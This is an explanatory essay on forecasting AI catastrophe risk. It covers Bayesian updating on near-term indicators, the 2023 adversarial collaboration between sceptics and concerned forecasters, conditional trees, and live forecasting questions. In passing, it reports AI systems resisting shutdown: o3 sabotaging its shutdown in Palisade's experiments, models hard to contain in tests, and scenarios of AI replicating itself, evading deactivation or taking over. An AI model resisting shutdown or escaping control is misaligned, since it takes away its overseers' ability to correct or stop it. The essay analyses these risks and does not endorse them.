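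Short-term questions are also a poor test of forecasts of small risks that build up over time. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.3% a year score almost identically after a year without a catastrophe, but they imply risks of 7% and 20% by the end of 2100.

Success in the Metaculus Cup is therefore little reason to trust the 12.3% probability that four leading AI models gave to a global catastrophe from AI by 2100. A better test would be to train a model only on text written before 1997 and give it Tetlock's questions about the following 25 years. The model would have far less text to learn from than today's models, but researchers would not have to wait until the 2050s for the result.

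## Replacing distant forecasts with questions that resolve sooner

If AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100, some earlier events become more likely, such as an AI system copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown. A question about such an event can serve as a near-term indicator if it resolves within a few years and the answer should change people's view of the distant outcome.

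### How an indicator changes an estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance. She picks an indicator that has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule, which the clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out in the 18th century, tells her how far to move. The overall chance that the indicator appears is:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

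Futures with a catastrophe account for 0.08 of that 0.44. If the indicator appears, her new estimate should be:

0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%

If the deadline passes without it, her estimate should fall to:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 4%

If the indicator had an 80% chance of appearing either way, her estimate would stay at 10% whether or not it appeared. For the same reason, even a dramatic event can't show whether optimists or pessimists are right if both groups think it equally likely.

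If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average 10%. Someone who expects, on average, to become more worried over the next few years should therefore be more worried already.

Bayes' rule also limits how much a likely event can raise an estimate. Observing an indicator can multiply the estimate by at most one divided by the indicator's own probability, which is about 2.3 in this example. An event with a 1% chance could multiply the estimate by up to 100, but the event probably won't happen.

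### The 2024 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven participants, who were concerned about AI risk, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. To recruit this second group, the institute started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

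The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's case well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited the political response to AI risk that spring.

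One sceptic raised a forecast tenfold, to one in ten million, by reasoning as Bayes' rule requires. The sceptic saw about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, which meant it was already too low.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such takeovers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading.

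### Which questions would change their minds

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 indicators. The participants then answered 37 forecasting questions, spending about ten minutes on most of them. The table shows seven of these questions and each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
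|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
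| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't have to average out as one person's estimates would.

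Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable, since people they trust would presumably have seen new evidence, but the question doesn't identify that evidence. Lethal technology also mattered to the sceptics' forecasts, and progress on alignment to the concerned group's. Both groups thought the coding milestone was more likely than not to be reached, but the median sceptic's risk estimate would be the same whether or not it was.

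The evaluators' question did most to bring the two groups together. It resolves as yes if METR, or a project with similar aims, concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the sceptic barely moves, so they end up 30.3 points apart. If it is no, they are 19.2 points apart. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance of a yes, so the expected gap is:

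0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is only about 5% smaller than the original 22.7-point gap. The gap shrinks only if the answer is no, which would make the concerned participant less worried.

An outside observer could learn more from the answer than the participants expected to. The sceptics put the probability of a yes at 1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. A yes would therefore favour the concerned group's view of what AI will soon be able to do by 25 to 1, while a no would favour the sceptics' view by only 1.3 to 1.

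The groups also expect very different timing, which helps explain why no question due by 2030 could settle much of their disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

### Where those questions stand in late 2026

The mathematics question has the clearest answer. It covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, and the Millennium Prize problems, one of which AI solved in September 2026. The sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group had. By the participants' own earlier estimates, it should barely change the sceptics' views and make the concerned group slightly less worried, so it was almost useless as an indicator of catastrophe, at least for these 22 people.

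The evaluators' question is harder to judge. Mills's November 2026 report of models that were hard to contain in tests is relevant to whether a model could avoid deactivation, but it has little on replication or acquiring resources. The report is also testimony from staff and others, while the question requires a conclusion from an evaluation project.

The major powers have not declared war on one another. One of the five named alignment researchers is Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argued that doom is nearly certain, so three of the other four would probably have to become much less worried for the question about the group to resolve as yes. Nobody can answer the question about the tournament's superforecasters until someone surveys them again in 2030.

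### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees, another method for finding informative questions. A tree starts with today's estimate of the risk and branches on the possible answers to each indicator question, with a new estimate for every combination of answers. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. They usually asked for a path to extinction with increasingly strong signs of danger at successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, given the ones before it. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top-rated question.

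The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters sceptical of AI risk spent about a minute on each. The researchers used their answers and other ratings to choose a smaller set for more careful forecasts.

The researchers measured a question's value by how much its answer would improve a forecaster's expected logarithmic score for extinction. The forecaster who starts at 10% can show how this works. Before she knows whether the indicator will appear, her expected score is:

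0.1 × ln(0.1) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) = −0.325

Her expected score becomes −0.474 if the indicator appears, because 18% is a less certain forecast than 10%, and −0.154 if it doesn't. The average is:

0.44 × (−0.474) + 0.56 × (−0.154) = −0.295

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would bring her score to 0. The indicator improves her score by 0.030 out of a possible 0.325, so it is worth about 9% of perfect knowledge. This is high for a real question. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3%, and the median sceptic's 9.5%.

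The superforecasters gave their highest average rating, 6.3%, to the question about an AI causing more than a million unintended deaths and the world responding weakly. The next, at 3.6%, was about AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life by 2030. It resolves yes if, for example, AI systems in one country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting 1% of the population for more than a year. The highest-rated of the popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold scored 0.28%.

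Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had already filtered the interview questions for value, while users of the two sites choose questions for many reasons. There were also only eight judges, so one who found a question very informative could raise its average a lot, as happened with the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life. But the popular questions scored so low that choosing different ones could probably make forecasting sites much more informative about catastrophe.

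McCaslin and colleagues have posted four of their most informative questions on Metaculus. Visitors can forecast each one and say how the answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. In a 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues suggested also testing how well forecasters predict which questions others will find informative.

### Live questions and their criteria

These questions come from the 2026 expert panel and the 2022 tournament.

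| Event | What counts | Median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm from AI | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Restriction on a model | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030 | Both groups 50% |
| Artificial general intelligence | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that it exists | Experts 9%, superforecasters 1% |
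| Deadly health emergencies | International emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, declared by 2030 | Both groups about two |

A yes on the harm question should not change most estimates of catastrophe very much. For example, someone who gives such an event a 62% chance and a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 5% chance could raise the second figure to at most 5%/0.62, or about 8%. An early event could justify a larger increase. Experts thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance that it happens at all, that makes it about 16% likely by 2031, so an event by then could multiply the estimate of catastrophe by as much as six.

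The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave the restriction question a 25% chance of resolving yes by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to new powers under the European Union's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026. They also noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. Others thought such restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary.

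On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the question covers only a system's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. This distinction matters because forecasters had given their probabilities for the narrower event. The order is still evidence that governments are willing to intervene.

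The Bostrom question uses one man's judgement as a proxy for a disputed concept. A yes would favour the experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030 on nuclear weapons use that causes many casualties, spending on computer research and the share of adults in work. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the answers to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction.

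### Warnings that prevent the disaster

If people act on a warning sign, its appearance may raise the risk much less than Bayes' rule alone suggests. Suppose the indicator in the first example appears, and there is a 50% chance that governments respond with measures that cut the remaining risk by three-quarters. The risk after the warning is then:

0.5 × 18.2% + 0.5 × 0.25 × 18.2% ≈ 11.4%

A forecaster who expects this should also start lower, at 7% instead of 10%. If governments were certain to respond and cut the risk by 90%, the risk after the warning would be 1.8%, about half the risk without a warning. Seeing the warning would then lower the forecaster's estimate.

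Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered an AI disaster causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by one ten times as large. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the estimate if they didn't happen. The group still disagreed, with one person at 90% and another at 6%.

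People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants often expected particular new policies to change their estimates very little. Yet within two months, several had lowered their estimates because politicians were taking notice, one of them from 60% to 30%.

One solution is to make the response part of the question. The superforecasters' top-rated question does this by requiring both mass deaths and a weak response. If the response is strong, the question resolves as no, and nobody can claim that the original danger was imaginary. But someone has to judge how strong the response was.

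### One event, two readings

People who agree on what happened can still draw opposite conclusions from it. One question in the collaboration was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said a yes would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that it would show how dangerous AI could become.

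The evaluators' question has the same problem. One concerned participant would lower their forecast from 60% to 3% after a yes, reasoning that a model willing to reveal such abilities to its testers is probably on our side. Two sceptics suspected that safety organisations have an incentive to report danger, so a yes might not convince them. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026 can also be read in two ways, because AI helped to create a military emergency but people caught the error in time. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often start from different views of the world, which makes it hard to compare their views through a shared list of questions.

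Loose criteria make these disputes worse. Another question in the collaboration resolves as yes if developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it has shown "power-seeking behavior", which includes steps to get around its developers' attempts to curtail it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in Palisade's experiments. If OpenAI later retired o3 simply because it had better models, the question could resolve as yes on a literal reading. A worried forecaster probably imagines engineers struggling to regain control, while a sceptic imagines something more like the retirement.

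Forecasters could reduce this problem by describing in advance the mildest and most serious events that would meet the criteria, and saying how much each would change their forecasts. They could also agree on who will judge whether the criteria have been met. For its question on American AI regulation, the collaboration planned to have a panel of experienced forecasters, half recommended by each side, settle any ambiguity.
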